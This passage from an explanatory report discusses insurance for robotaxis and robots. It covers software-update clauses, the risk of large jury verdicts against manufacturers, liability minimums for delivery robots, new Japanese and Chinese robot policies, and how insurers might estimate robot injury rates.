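- respond to emergencies and have a backup for failed systems
- record which systems were in use at the time of an accident

The criteria are voluntary and overlap with the UN approval rules. They set no maximum error rate for the pedestrian detector. An insurer can use them to decide whether a car is automated, which in Britain determines who is liable.

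#### Updates during the policy

A motor policy usually lasts a year, and a robotaxi may receive many software updates in that time. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* recommends clauses that cover how the operator controls changes and require it to give the insurer its release notes. Underwriters would also want crash rates for each software version, performance results in rain and low light, and the company's procedure for returning to an older version after a fault.

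Release notes alone may not help an insurer much in judging how a software update changes the risk. "Improved behaviour at junctions" could mean that the car now waits longer or pulls out into smaller gaps. Crash rates by version are better evidence, but a version used for only six weeks may not cover enough miles to produce a reliable rate. An insurer could also ask for simulation results, or reserve the right to change the price after a major update.

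### Why fewer injuries may not mean lower losses

In 2025 the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that the cost of insuring automated vehicles would fall from about $0.50 a mile to $0.23 by 2040, according to Fortune (2025). The argument is that safer cars cause fewer claims. But the claims that remain could be larger.

Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reported in October that a leading underwriter had warned of "nuclear verdicts" in US courts, which are exceptionally large jury awards, usually above $10 million. If automated cars cause 92% fewer injury claims, the average claim would have to become 12.5 times as large to cancel the saving. With a 71% reduction, the cautious end of the interval, it would have to become only about 3.4 times as large.

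Awards could grow that much because injured people would sue manufacturers instead of drivers. Someone who sues a driver can often recover little more than the driver's policy limit. Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025) expects claims to move to manufacturers and their suppliers, whose policies have higher limits. The law firm cites a Florida case against Tesla in which a jury awarded $329 million. Spread over all the driverless miles Waymo had driven by June 2026, an award of that size would cost about $1.21 a mile, more than twice Goldman's starting figure.

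The Florida case is an imperfect guide to robotaxis. It concerned Autopilot, a driver assistance system, and the jury put most of the blame for the crash on the driver. Much of the award was punitive damages, which insurers can't always cover. A robotaxi company has no driver to share the blame, but it may have better recordings to use in its defense.

The warning therefore seems right, but there have been too few verdicts to estimate the size of the risk. It matters most for small operators. A company that drives a million miles a year can't recover the cost of one large award through its fares, and California's $5 million minimum would cover only a small part of it. Weightmans similarly says that in Britain a few widely reported accidents involving children or pedestrians could make insurers raise their prices, even if the overall safety record stays good.

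### Robots

Robots have no general equivalent of compulsory motor insurance. Which policy pays usually depends on who gets hurt. If an industrial robot injures a worker, the employer's compulsory insurance normally pays, and the insurer may then claim against the robot's maker. In the United States, workers' compensation pays without proof of fault, while British employers must carry at least £5 million of liability cover. If the robot injures a visitor, the factory's general liability policy may pay, unless it has one of the new AI exclusions.

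#### Delivery robots

A delivery robot on the pavement can injure bystanders, like a car, but the EU's compulsory motor insurance rules generally cover only vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. The rules therefore don't cover a robot limited to walking pace, although a member state can still require insurance for it.

Florida and Texas require operators of small delivery robots to have at least $100,000 of general liability cover, a fiftieth of California's minimum for automated cars. A slow, light robot is less dangerous than a car, but an elderly person who trips over one could break a hip and easily have a claim above $100,000. In Florida, that amount can cover a company's whole fleet, so it might have to pay for two bad accidents.

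#### Industrial and humanoid robots

Insurers have started to sell policies written for robots. PYMNTS describes two of them:

| Insurer | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, Japan | AI robot insurance, due on sale in November 2026. It pays for repairs, injuries to other people, damage to their property, and replacement workers or hired robots | About 20% above conventional industrial cover |
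| CPIC, China | Humanoid robot insurance | By the day, week or month |

The Japanese policy combines cover that a factory might otherwise buy separately. Because the policy may also cover more kinds of loss, the 20% surcharge doesn't mean the insurer considers AI robots 20% more dangerous. The cost of replacement workers could matter to a factory that depends on the robot, even if the robot never hurts anybody.

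CPIC's short policy periods would suit a company that hires a humanoid for a trade fair. Time insured is a cruder measure of risk than miles, because a robot that stands in a display case all day costs the same per day to insure as one that carries boxes through a crowd. Hours of movement near people would be a better basis for the premium, but somebody would have to record them and the insurer would have to trust the record.

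A surcharge or a daily price doesn't show what technical evidence the insurer wants. For a walking robot, an insurer could reasonably require a speed limit near people, a tested way to stop without falling on anyone, and notice of any update to the robot's controller. These conditions matter even more for home robots, which one of the new British policies covers, than for factory robots, because children and pets can't be trained to keep clear the way factory workers can.

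Insurers could also start building the record that motor insurers already have. A thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year would work two million hours in total. If none of them injured anybody, the zero-failure rule would support a rate below about 1.5 injuries per million hours, provided the robots worked in similar conditions and kept the same software. One robot maker might need several years to collect that much evidence, but insurers could pool records from many makers much sooner. They would have to separate the records by design and software version, because data from safe arms bolted to factory floors could make humanoids look safer than they are.
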